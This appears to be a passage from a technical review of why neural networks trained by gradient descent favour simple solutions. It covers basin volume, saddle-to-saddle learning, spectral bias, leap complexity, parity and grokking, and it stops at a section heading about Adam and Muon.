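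The effects of width and depth were different in experiments on image classifiers. Peleg and Hein found that extra width barely affected Guess and Check but improved SGD, whose solutions left a larger margin between the training images and the class boundary. Extra depth made Guess and Check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. In Pakman and colleagues' counts, the wider network did slightly better than the base network under random sampling in five of six cases, and the deeper one did better in three and worse in three.

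Results for infinitely wide or deep networks may not predict how one extra layer affects a small classifier. The effect of depth should also depend on the task. A deep factorisation favours rank-one matrices, which helps only when the unknown matrix is simple in that way. Peleg and Hein found that deeper random classifiers were less likely to fit the training images, which suggests that the extra layers made their functions more complex.

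### The volume around a single solution

Some researchers use "volume" to mean the size of the low-loss region around one trained network, often called its basin, rather than the total volume of all solutions with a given test accuracy. This links the volume hypothesis to the older idea that flat minima generalise better. A minimum is flat if the weights can change a fair amount without raising the training loss much, and sharp if small changes raise it a lot. Flat minima have more volume, and researchers have often found that they do generalise better. One argument for why they do is that they need less precise weights, which take fewer bits to store.

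Flatness is hard to define because rescaling a network's weights can change it without changing the function. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 100 and dividing the next by 100 gives the same function, but a change of fixed size in either layer now has a very different effect on the output. Because this rescaling can continue without limit, a basin can also have infinite volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid infinite volumes by weighting each region by the probability of drawing starting weights there.

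Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used a simpler method to study how basins change with more data. They start at a trained network and measure how far the weights can move in each of 500 random directions before the training loss passes a threshold, usually 0.1. In a network with n weights, the basin's volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of these distances, so the longest distance dominates the average. With 10,000 weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10^43 times as much. The method also misses any part of the basin that a straight line from the centre can't reach, so it is better for comparing basins than for measuring their volume.

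Fan and colleagues trained some networks on 60 MNIST images and others on all 60,000, then measured the size of each network's basin using only the loss on the 60 images. Networks trained on the full set classified an average of about 98% of new images correctly, compared with about 68% for those trained on 60. Both groups fitted the 60 images, but the networks trained on the full set had much smaller, sharper basins. Solutions that fitted the 60 images and generalized well therefore existed, but training on those images alone didn't find them.

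More data changes which basins are large. Nearly every basin shrinks, because weight changes that used to be harmless now cause errors on the added images. The basins of networks trained on few images shrink fastest and often vanish, so the largest basins left are those of the better networks. For a simple network on MNIST, the longest distance fell roughly as the number of training images to the power −0.18, so 1,000 times as many images would reduce it to about 28% of its original length. In a network with 10,000 weights, that would reduce the basin's volume by a factor of about 10^5,500.

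Sharpness alone does not show how well a network generalises. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the networks still fitted the original images but generalised badly, and their basins were usually smaller. When they kept the data fixed and used an optimiser that looks for flat regions, the basins grew and test accuracy improved modestly. So among networks trained on the same data, flatter minima can generalise better, even though training on more data leads to sharper minima and better generalisation.

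These results are consistent with Peleg and Hein's, because SGD can find better solutions than a random draw would and still miss much better ones that fit the same few images.

Basin size didn't always predict where training ended. On a spiral-shaped classification task and on arithmetic with remainders, networks trained on larger training sets sometimes had smaller basins than networks trained on still more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that small basins of one kind may be so numerous that their total volume is large. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test by measuring single basins, since a large basin would support it and a small one wouldn't count against it.

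The two meanings of volume can diverge widely on the arithmetic task. Networks trained on it sometimes fit the training data long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. Fan and colleagues found that the basin shrank steadily during this delay, so the solution that generalised was sharper than the earlier one. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that solutions with a high total volume have an especially large advantage in networks that show grokking, and that gradient-based optimisers can trap these networks in solutions that don't generalise. Both findings can be true if the solutions that generalise are very numerous but have narrow basins.

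## Why does gradient descent learn simple parts of a task first?

On a wide matrix factorisation, random sampling does no better than chance, but gradient descent can recover a low-rank matrix from a few of its entries. This is probably because gradient descent builds up the matrix one rank at a time if the weights start small. When a rank-one matrix fits all the known entries, training can stop before it builds the higher-rank matrices that would also fit. Small linear networks also learn one rank at a time, and we can calculate by hand when they learn each rank.

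### Two components, two drops in the loss

In a linear network, each neuron passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. Suppose such a network has two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs, and the correct outputs are 2x₁ and x₂, where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Averaging the product of each correct output and each input over the data gives a table with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any such table splits into independent components, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The strength s of a component is called its singular value, and here the singular values are 2 and 1.

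Suppose that each component passes through one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second. The network multiplies the component by ab, which should equal s. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

The growth of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so small weights grow slowly. If both start at a small value ε, they stay equal. While ab is tiny, the equation is nearly da/dt = sa, which gives a = εe^(st). The component has no visible effect on the output until a is close to 1, which happens at about

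t = ln(1/ε)/s

With ε = 0.001, that time is about 3.5 for the component of strength 2 and 6.9 for the component of strength 1. At time 3.5, the weights for the weak component have grown only to about 0.03, so their product is 0.001. The loss starts at 2.5, drops to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong component, and stays there until about time 5.5. It then falls towards zero.

Both flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss. When all the weights are zero, gradient descent can't change a or b, because the gradient for each is zero when the other is zero, but increasing both together would lower the loss. Near the second saddle, the network has learned the strong component, and the weights for the weak one are still close to zero.

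Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published a similar analysis in 2014. They assumed, as in the calculation above, that the starting weights already line up with the components. Zhang and colleagues proved that small random weights line up by themselves under the simplified equations that hold near zero. When the weights for the strongest component reach a size of about 1, the others are only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. In the example this is √0.001, or about 0.03, as before.

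### From one saddle to the next

Zhang and colleagues extend this picture to many other networks. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has trained until its gradient is zero, but one neuron is not enough to fit the data. Adding a second neuron with all its weights at zero doesn't change the function, and in most common networks the gradient stays zero. But the larger network could fit the data better by using the new neuron, so this point is usually a saddle. A network with many neurons therefore has saddles that match the solutions of networks with one neuron, two neurons and so on. Fukumizu and Amari discovered this hierarchy in 2000 for ordinary two-layer networks, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to convolutional and attention-based ones.

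A wide network can also keep behaving like a narrow one as it trains. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one neuron. A neuron with all its weights at zero stays at zero, and in a ReLU network, two neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. With enough of these constraints, a network of 1,000 neurons can act like a network of one or two. Relaxing one constraint at a saddle gives the network one more effective neuron. Gradient flow then takes it to a solution of the slightly larger network, which is either another saddle or the end of training.

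Random starting weights never meet these constraints exactly, but the network can still stay close to the paths if some of its weights grow much faster than the rest, as they did for the strong component. The other weights are still near zero when the fast ones become large, so the network is almost a narrow one. Training then slows down near the matching saddle until the next group of weights grows large enough.

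A simple function, in this theory, is one that needs few units, and the type of unit depends on the network:

| Network | Unit | A simpler function has |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Neuron | Lower rank |
| ReLU | Neuron | Fewer kinks |
| Convolutional | Kernel | Fewer kernels |
| Self-attention | Attention head | Fewer heads |

A kink is a bend in the function where a ReLU neuron switches on or off. A kernel is a small pattern detector that a network slides across an image, and an attention head combines information from different positions in a text. This kind of simplicity depends as much on the architecture as on the function. For example, a network whose neurons square their input can compute x² with one neuron, but a ReLU network needs many kinks to approximate it.

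### Head starts

In a linear network, the strengths of the components in the data determine which weights grow fastest. The starting weights matter more in networks that Zhang and colleagues call quadratic. These include linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in language models, and networks with squaring neurons.

The simplest equation for quadratic growth, dv/dt = v², has the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t), where v₀ is the starting value. A weight that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 at time 999. One that starts at 0.0008 has reached only 0.004 by then, so a 25% head start has turned into a 250-fold lead. In a linear network, where growth is exponential, a neuron that starts 25% ahead in some direction stays only 25% ahead.

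Zhang and colleagues find that the two mechanisms produce different kinds of weights. Stages set by the data produce low-rank weights, which can be spread over all the neurons, while stages set by the starting weights produce sparse weights, which are large in a few neurons and near zero in the rest.

They checked the distinction in simulations with three components. When they made all the strengths equal, the plateaus between components disappeared in the linear network but only became shorter in linear self-attention. Adding neurons had little effect on the linear network, while adding attention heads shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because with more random starting values, the largest ones lie closer together. The simulated models are tiny, but the tests are good ones because a theory with only one mechanism would not predict both results.

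Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, starting from weights of about one millionth. The loss fell in two steps. For the digits 0 and 1, the strengths that govern the linear network's two plateaus are 4.20 and 3.90, and the second drop came soon after the first. For 3 and 5, which look more alike, the strengths are 4.62 and 1.38, and the plateau between the drops was much longer. The first component is probably what the two digits share, and the second is how they differ.

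### When the stages disappear

Plateaus depend heavily on the size of the starting weights. In the two-component example, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.1 moves the two drops to about times 1.2 and 2.3 but hardly shortens them. The strong component takes about 1.1 units of time to go from 10% to 90% learned, and the weak one takes about 2.2, so the drops now overlap and the plateau disappears.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus gradually shortened as the initial random weights got larger. With intermediate-sized weights, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. With large ones, a network generally doesn't pass near the saddles. It may instead be in the lazy regime, where each weight changes very little and the neural tangent kernel describes training well. The loss then falls smoothly, but the network still learns some components faster than others,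 so a smooth loss curve isn't evidence that a network learned everything at once.

Large starting weights don't always remove the stages. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large weights of low rank, the loss dropped quickly at first and then showed plateaus. These networks start far from any saddle but close to one of the paths on which they act like narrow networks. If the starting rank was exactly what the task required, the loss had just one fast drop.

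Small starting weights don't guarantee stages either. A linear network with a single output has only one component to learn, so it has no plateau after the initial one. Tanh neurons are nearly linear for small inputs, so a tanh network also starts by growing rank-one weights. But once the weights are large, neurons with proportional weights no longer act as a single neuron, because tanh(2x) is not twice tanh(x), and there is then no mechanism that leads the network to the next saddle.

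### How much is proved?

Zhang and colleagues proved that the narrow solutions and the connecting paths exist in a broad class of networks, including deep ones, but they did not prove that training follows the paths. Proving that would require knowing how close a network must be to a path to reach the next saddle before drifting away, which nobody has worked out in general.

Mathematicians have proved the whole sequence for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own separate chain of weights, in the limit of very small starting weights. For ordinary linear networks, results cover the whole sequence when the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are already aligned. Without those assumptions, theory covers training only up to the first saddle after the start. For ReLU networks and transformers, the account relies on simulations and rough arguments about which weights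 grow fastest.

Separate theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion for two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few of many inputs. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) concludes that SGD learns such targets in sequence, moving from saddle to saddle, and that the time needed depends on the largest number of new inputs it must learn at once. The proof covers a particular class of functions and makes technical assumptions about how SGD runs. All of these results concern plain gradient methods, and optimisers that rescale their updates, such as Muon, may leave saddles differently.

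### Leaving the first saddle in a deep network

Two papers from 2026 study deep nonlinear networks, but only how they leave the saddle at zero. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied the direction in which the weights of a ReLU network can grow fastest, and proved that the weights in the deeper layers are close to rank one along it. The guarantee is rather weak, since the guaranteed gap between the largest singular value and the others grows only as the fourth root of the layer's position, so it doubles when the layer is 16 times deeper.

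The early layers can be more complicated, so the part of a solution that grows fastest is not always the simplest by rank. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points evenly spaced around a circle and labels that alternate between neighbours. In a three-layer network, the best rank-one direction has an escape speed of about 0.41, but a direction with rank two in the first layer has a speed of 0.5. Gradient descent found the faster direction in many runs, and more often in wider networks.

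Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits from small starting weights and saw two saddles. After the first, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second dominant value appeared towards the end of training. This fits the idea that rank rises in stages. They list the later stages as a conjecture, along with the assumption that gradient descent in wide networks finds the fastest escape direction.

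*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth activations such as tanh or GELU. The duration depends on r, the number of layers that start with small weights of size ε while the other layers start at normal size. The total number of layers affects only the constant factors.

| Layers with small weights | Escape time grows as | Value for ε = 0.001 |
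|---|---|---|
| 1 | A constant | 1 |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | About 7 |
| 3 | 1/ε | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 1 million |

The pattern follows from the same kind of equation as before. When a signal passes through r small layers, each layer grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other r − 1. With two layers, growth is exponential. With three, it follows the quadratic equation dv/dt = v² and takes about 1/ε time. In simulations of four-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues found that connections that skip a layer sped up learning, because the skipped layers could stay near zero while the others grew.

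The escape time is also inversely proportional to Γ, the magnitude of the average product of the input and the correct output. With two equally common classes labelled −1 and 1, Γ is half the distance between the two classes' average inputs, so the network escapes sooner when those averages are further apart.

Rawal and DeWeese proved that if the network has a single output, all the features that contribute to this average leave the first saddle together, which goes against the idea that each feature always gets its own stage. The linear case would lead us to expect this, since a network with tiny weights is almost linear and a linear map to one output has only one component. The proof covers only the first escape, so the features could still separate later.

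The formula applies only when Γ is above zero. For some targets, such as the parity of several bits, no single input is correlated with the answer, so the network gets no such signal. A function can therefore need few neurons and still be hard to find. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) proves that, for an idealised learner with noisy gradients, discovering a parity can require a much more varied set of neurons than computing it does.

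### What ordinary networks learn first

Researchers had seen networks progress from simple to complex functions before they had a general theory of why. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Kalimeris and colleagues reported that a linear classifier could account for nearly all of a network's early progress. They measured how much of the network's information about the labels the linear classifier shared, rather than just comparing accuracy, because two classifiers can both be right 70% of the time but on different images.

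They then compared a deep image classifier with shallower convolutional networks. The results supported their conjecture that a network first matches each simpler model, then learns more without losing what that model had captured. They acknowledged that the right measure of complexity was unclear and might depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. Counting layers was convenient, but the experiment can't show that it was the right measure.

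Small weights only partly explain near-linear behaviour. They make a tanh network almost linear, but a ReLU has a kink at zero, so shrinking its weights doesn't make it linear. For ReLU networks, the theory predicts few kinks rather than none. In practice, networks also start with much larger weights than the theory assumes.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) shows that classifiers trained with SGD use simple statistics of the data before more complex ones. For images, the simplest statistics are averages, such as the typical brightness of each pixel in each class. Covariances come next, and record how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics come after that. They involve three or more pixels at once and capture features such as edges.

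The theory of saddles predicts at least the start of this sequence. A nearly linear network can respond only to correlations between inputs and labels, and for a classifier these come from the class averages. The theory doesn't directly predict the later steps, because its own steps are defined by the number of units, not by the order of the statistics.

A common test is to give the network artificial data that match the real data only in their simpler statistics. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) did this in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* with a network trained to remove noise from small greyscale photographs. They made random images with the same averages and covariances as the photographs but no other structure. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the network removed noise equally well from both. After that it did better on the photographs, so it must have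 started to use higher-order statistics. The same happened with pictures of faces.

Language models learn in a similar order. In text, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) and of short token sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that models capture these well early in training and fit more complex structure later. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites Chang and Bergen's finding that language models form, early in training, a subnetwork that predicts the next token from the current one. But short sequences are also much more frequent than any particular long one, so we can't tell from these results whether models learn these patterns first because they are simple or because they are common.

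Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, separated simple and complex statistics in another way, by treating each image as a sum of waves. The strengths of the waves, called amplitudes, determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, at least for textures that look similar everywhere. The phases describe how the waves line up and hold the information about edges. The researchers trained a two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first the swap made little difference, so the network was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the originals, which means it had begun to use the phases.

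They also proved that if all the waves are equally strong on average, so that phases are the only clue, a single neuron trained on inputs with N pixels needs more than about N³ examples to learn them. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million. Bardone and colleagues proved a similar gap for a simple noise-removing network, which needs a number of examples roughly proportional to N to learn covariances but at least about N³ to learn fourth-order statistics.

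In both studies, the gap could nearly vanish when the data had more structure. In natural images, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. Ricci and colleagues showed that this can reduce the number of examples needed to learn the phases to little more than N, even when the amplitudes are the same in both classes. Bardone and colleagues found that learning fourth-order statistics takes only about N examples if they share hidden causes with the covariances. In such data, learning the simple statistics first helps the network find the complex ones.

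## How much longer do complicated functions take, and when does the simpler solution come last?

For very wide networks, a formula gives how long each part of a task takes to learn. If such a network trains in the lazy regime, where its weights barely change, its training error splits into independent components, each shrinking at its own constant rate λ. After time t, a fraction e^(−λt) of the component remains. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) derives this for gradient flow. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for two-layer networks that are wide but not infinitely wide.

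A component falls to 1% of its original size when λt reaches ln 100, about 4.6. This happens at t = 4.6 when λ = 1, and at t = 460 when λ = 0.01.

### Slow waves before fast ones

The components with a large λ are usually functions that vary slowly with the input. Networks therefore tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, which is called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a deep ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest.

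They also moved the weights of a trained network in random directions. This damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Fast waves therefore need more precise weights, so functions with fast waves are probably rarer in the search space as well as slower to learn.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) measures how learning time grows with frequency in four experiments with inputs on a circle. The time a network needed to get within 5% of a wave grew roughly as the square of the wave's frequency, with exponents between 1.94 and 2.15, so a wave with ten times the frequency took about 100 times as long. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), learning time in the lazy regime grows as a power of the frequency for ReLU networks but exponentially for smooth activations such as tanh.

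When a function has many inputs, its degree also affects how long it takes to learn. Cao and colleagues studied inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. When d is large, the speed of learning that their theorem guarantees falls by a factor of about d for each extra degree. With 100 dimensions, a cubic component could take 10,000 times as long to learn as a linear one.

These gaps depend on the training method. Jiang and colleagues analysed the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which rescales each step using an estimate of how the loss curves. This changes the decay rate from λ to λ/(μ + λ), where μ is a constant that the user sets. With μ = 0.01, the two components in the earlier example would fall to 1% at times 4.7 and 9.2 instead of 4.6 and 460. The slow component would then take about twice as long as the fast one, rather than 100 times as long.

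### Leap complexity

In the lazy regime, a network can't take advantage of a target that depends on only a few of its inputs. A method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of d^D examples or more to learn a polynomial of degree D in d inputs, even if the polynomial uses only three of them. Networks whose weights move further can learn from fewer examples, and how many fewer depends on whether the target has parts that are easy to learn first.

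*SGD learning on neural networks* makes this precise with a measure called the leap. Suppose that every input is −1 or 1 and that the target is a sum of terms, each a product of inputs. When the terms are put in order, each one introduces some number of inputs that no earlier term contains. The leap is the largest of these numbers, using the order that makes the largest number as small as possible.

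The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because its only term introduces three inputs at once. The longer formula x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those already in use. (For inputs with a normal distribution, powers count as well, so a cubic term in a single input can also have a leap of 3.)

The paper conjectures that SGD needs about d^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps when each step uses a new example. A step takes about d operations per neuron, so the total time is about d^max(Leap, 2). The table gives these scalings for d = 100, without constants or logarithmic factors.

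| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Total time | Examples for a fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 100 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |

The longest formula is about 100 times faster to learn than the shortest because its signal is stronger at the start of training. The product x₁x₂x₃ is uncorrelated with each single input and with each pair, so the gradient points only very weakly towards the three relevant inputs. For a product of k inputs, the signal is about d^(−(k−1)/2), which is 0.01 here. Detecting a signal 100 times weaker through noise takes about 100² times as many examples, which gives the 10⁴ steps in the table.

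In the longer formula, x₁ has a strong signal of its own. Once the network responds to x₁, the term x₁x₂ makes x₂ easy to find, and x₃ follows in the same way. An experiment with 100 inputs showed the same pattern. The target's four terms introduced one, four, four and five new inputs, and the network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each drop in the loss.

The conjecture excludes a small set of special cases, and the proof covers only some of the rest. The proof applies to two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, weights of limited size, and layers trained one after the other. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved a matching lower bound for ordinary SGD on a broad set of networks. The exponent in their bound depends on the information exponent, which is roughly the degree of the target's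 lowest non-constant term.

Both results assume that SGD uses each example only once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch just twice lets gradient descent beat the limit for many functions. Most practical training makes several passes through the data, so the leap is a better guide to which functions are hard than to how long a real training run will take.

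Real inputs also vary by different amounts. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) replaces a two-layer network with a few simple equations that allow for this. In these equations, the time needed to learn the product of two inputs is inversely proportional to the product of their standard deviations, so halving both standard deviations makes learning take four times as long. The square of an input is learned √2 times faster than a product of two different inputs with the same spread, which experiments confirmed. The equations also predicted roughly when each step of a three-term staircase would occur. Turnbull and colleagues call this agreement surprising because they did not derive the equations rigorously from the network. The predictions get worse when individual neurons specialise strongly.

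### Parity and hidden progress

With inputs of −1 and 1, a product of k inputs is the parity of k bits, so parity has the largest possible leap for its number of inputs. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the parity of two, three or four bits hidden among 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network designs with a wide range of batch sizes, loss functions and starting weights. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to a perfect solution within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the total number of bits, and the exponent increased with k.

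The loss usually stayed flat for most of the run and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found several signs that the networks were not searching at random, although a random search through the 27,405 ways to choose four bits from 30 would also succeed eventually and could produce a similar curve.

In a million trials on one small problem, no run finished almost at once, as some should in a random search, where the first draw is as likely to succeed as any later one. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights. Runs that shared starting weights but saw different examples finished at similar times, whereas luck in a random search would vary with the examples. Adding neurons beyond a certain point didn't speed up learning, although it would give a random search more chances.

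The weights changed steadily during the plateau. For one kind of starting weight, Barak and colleagues proved that the average gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others. Each step therefore strengthens the right connections a little, but the output barely improves until all of them are strong. They also proved that an idealised network spends nearly all of its training time before its error falls below 49%, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest change in any weight since the start of training rose well before the loss fell, so it is a better measure of progress than the loss.

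### Noisy features in transformers

When data are noisy, a preference for simple functions can lead a network to learn the wrong one. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed labels from clean strings of bits, flipped some of the bits at random, trained networks on the noisy strings, and tested them on clean ones. Transformers learned the parity of four of 20 bits more often than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. On some majority functions with modest noise, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs.

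But transformers usually failed when the label was a randomly chosen function of a few bits. They predicted labels from noisy strings almost as well as possible, yet they had learned the wrong function. For example, suppose the label copies bit 1, except that it reverses when bits 2, 3 and 4 are all 1. If noise flips each bit a quarter of the time, then when those three bits all appear to be 1, they were all 1 in the clean string only 42% of the time (0.75³). So the best prediction from noisy strings is to copy bit 1 and ignore the exception, but this rule is wrong for one clean string in eight.

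Parity doesn't have this problem, since the true function is also the best guess from noisy inputs. Success on parity is therefore weak evidence that transformers can recover other functions from noisy data.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) put the noise in the labels instead, and compared transformers with plain multilayer networks. The label depended on about half the bits in each string. Transformers did better with noisy labels, while the plain networks did better with longer strings. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause of these differences.

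With a fixed number of training steps, more data could even make transformers worse. On clean strings of 18 bits, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps reached 75.7% test accuracy with 8,000 training examples but only 50.1%, no better than guessing, with 80,000. It also scored about 50% on the 80,000 training examples, so it had not learned them. The extra data had slowed training down, and with 100,000 steps the transformer learned all 80,000 examples and got every test example right.

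### When the general rule comes last

In grokking, the simpler solution comes last, unlike in the cases so far, where the harder function took longer. The network first memorises its training examples and only much later finds a general rule, which is much shorter than the list of examples.

Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, on small arithmetic tasks. In a typical task, the network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtracts 59 if the sum is 59 or more. This rule fits in a sentence, while a list of the answers to half of the 3,481 pairs would take about 10,000 bits.

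Varma and colleagues suggested in 2023 that two circuits, or groups of weights that together do one job, compete inside the network. One memorises the examples and the other applies the rule. The network learns the memorising circuit quickly, but that circuit needs a larger weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. On this account, the network memorises first, and weight decay then slowly shifts it towards the rule-applying circuit, which can fit the same examples with smaller weights.

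*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) turns this idea into a formula. If the norm shrinks by a constant proportion per step, the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two solutions' norms. At 0.1% per step, for example, the norm takes about 690 steps to halve and 1,390 to fall to a quarter.

Ordinary training runs are consistent with this. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 14 runs with a clear delay, and in all of them it was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised the data. Runs in which the norm shrank faster generalised sooner. But a falling norm could accompany grokking without causing it.

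Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by controlling the norm. They first trained networks on addition with remainders without constraining the norm, and found that for a given task and strength of weight decay, the networks always generalised at nearly the same norm. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks still generalised, so the norm doesn't have to fall to a particular level, but a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time they took.

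This is good evidence that the norm affects the delay in these networks, but weaker evidence for competing circuits, because Truong and colleagues did not manipulate the circuits. The effect changed in networks with layer normalisation, where the overall size of the weights affects the output less.

Other networks grok while their norm rises. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports this for addition and subtraction without weight decay. Those networks were trained on the outputs of another network that had already learned the rule, which may have given them help that ordinary training doesn't. Jiang and colleagues didn't use another network's outputs. They trained networks on handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times their usual size. The norm rose, fell or stayed level depending on the optimiser, and the networks grokked each time. Grokking therefore doesn't always require a falling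 norm.

Jiang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the network first fits the training data in the lazy regime, where it can't learn new features, and generalises only after it leaves that regime. If so, a method that speeds up the slow components should shorten the delay before generalisation. The Levenberg-Marquardt method did shorten it, but final test accuracy was lower than with ordinary methods. Switching to an ordinary method partway through restored the accuracy. This supports their explanation, although changing the optimiser affects more than how long the network stays in the lazy regime.

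### A race that depends on size

Both explanations assume that memorising is faster than finding the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long each takes, using small transformers and division with remainders. To time memorisation, they trained the network on random answers, which follow no rule, and counted the passes through the data it needed to learn them.

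Larger networks memorised much faster. Memorisation time depended mainly on how much of the network's storage capacity the answers would fill. By the fitted formula, memorising takes about 3,100 passes if the answers would fill half the capacity and 37 if they would fill a tenth. The time needed to find the rule fell less steeply as networks grew.

Small networks therefore learned the rule before they could memorise the examples, and generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise everything. Larger networks memorised the examples first and learned the rule later, which is grokking. The network size at which learning the rule and memorising the examples took equally long predicted fairly well where consistent grokking began, but with a systematic error.

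Song and Ye also predicted that no network would grok consistently when the task used remainders after division by a prime larger than about 168. They tested the primes 197 and 199, and no network size showed a delay in all ten runs. So whether the simpler solution comes last depends on the size of the network as well as the task.

### The low-hanging fruit argument

Grokking networks eventually find the general rule. But *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from a 2023 research programme, suggests that gradient descent may often end up with a collection of partial solutions, even when a single simpler solution exists. The post argues that gradient descent makes whatever change most easily lowers the loss at each stage, and that adding to a partial solution is easier than starting again.

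A search could find a complicated solution before a simpler one if it can find the complicated one in parts. Suppose a circuit works only when ten settings are all correct, and a random guess gets each setting right half the time. Finding the circuit takes about 1,000 guesses (2¹⁰). If two such circuits solve a task and each lowers the loss by itself, a search can find one, keep it and then find the other. This takes about 2,000 guesses in total. A single circuit with 15 settings that solves the same task would be simpler than the pair, which has 20, but finding it takes about 33,000 guesses if it doesn't lower the loss until all 15 are right.

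The parity experiments show that gradient descent doesn't guess, so the exact numbers don't apply to it. The results on leap complexity support the general point that a long solution with useful intermediate steps can be easier to learn than a short one without them. However, these results compare different targets, while the low-hanging fruit argument is about two solutions to the same task.

In the first of the post's two experiments, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and either one was enough to identify the label. Recognising the digit was about as complex as recognising the pattern, and the network learned both at similar rates, in separate modules. Learning both makes sense if neither module is perfect. If each recognises 90% of images and their failures are independent, using both leaves only 1% unrecognised, so the second module still lowers the loss.

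The second experiment used addition with remainders. Networks can solve this task by arranging the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. The trained network had several circles, each of which gave part of the answer. They formed in sequence, which fits the argument, but often two or three at a time. The post acknowledges that this is hard to explain if training always takes the single easiest step.

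Both experiments show that networks combine partial solutions. Neither included a simpler complete solution that the network could have learned instead, so they don't test the most distinctive part of the argument.

In some of Paren's datasets, five easy features each matched the label 60% of the time, and one harder feature always matched it. If the easy features' errors are independent, a majority vote among the five is right only about 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the harder feature once it had 10 bits or more, unless the easy features had only two bits each. Without the easy features, both could learn a 16-bit feature from the same number of examples.

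The easy features may have drawn the networks away from the perfect one, but they also lengthened each input by as many as 30 bits, which makes any feature harder to find. A fairer comparison would replace the easy features with random bits and see whether the networks then learned the perfect feature.

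## Do Adam and Muon keep the preference for simple solutions?

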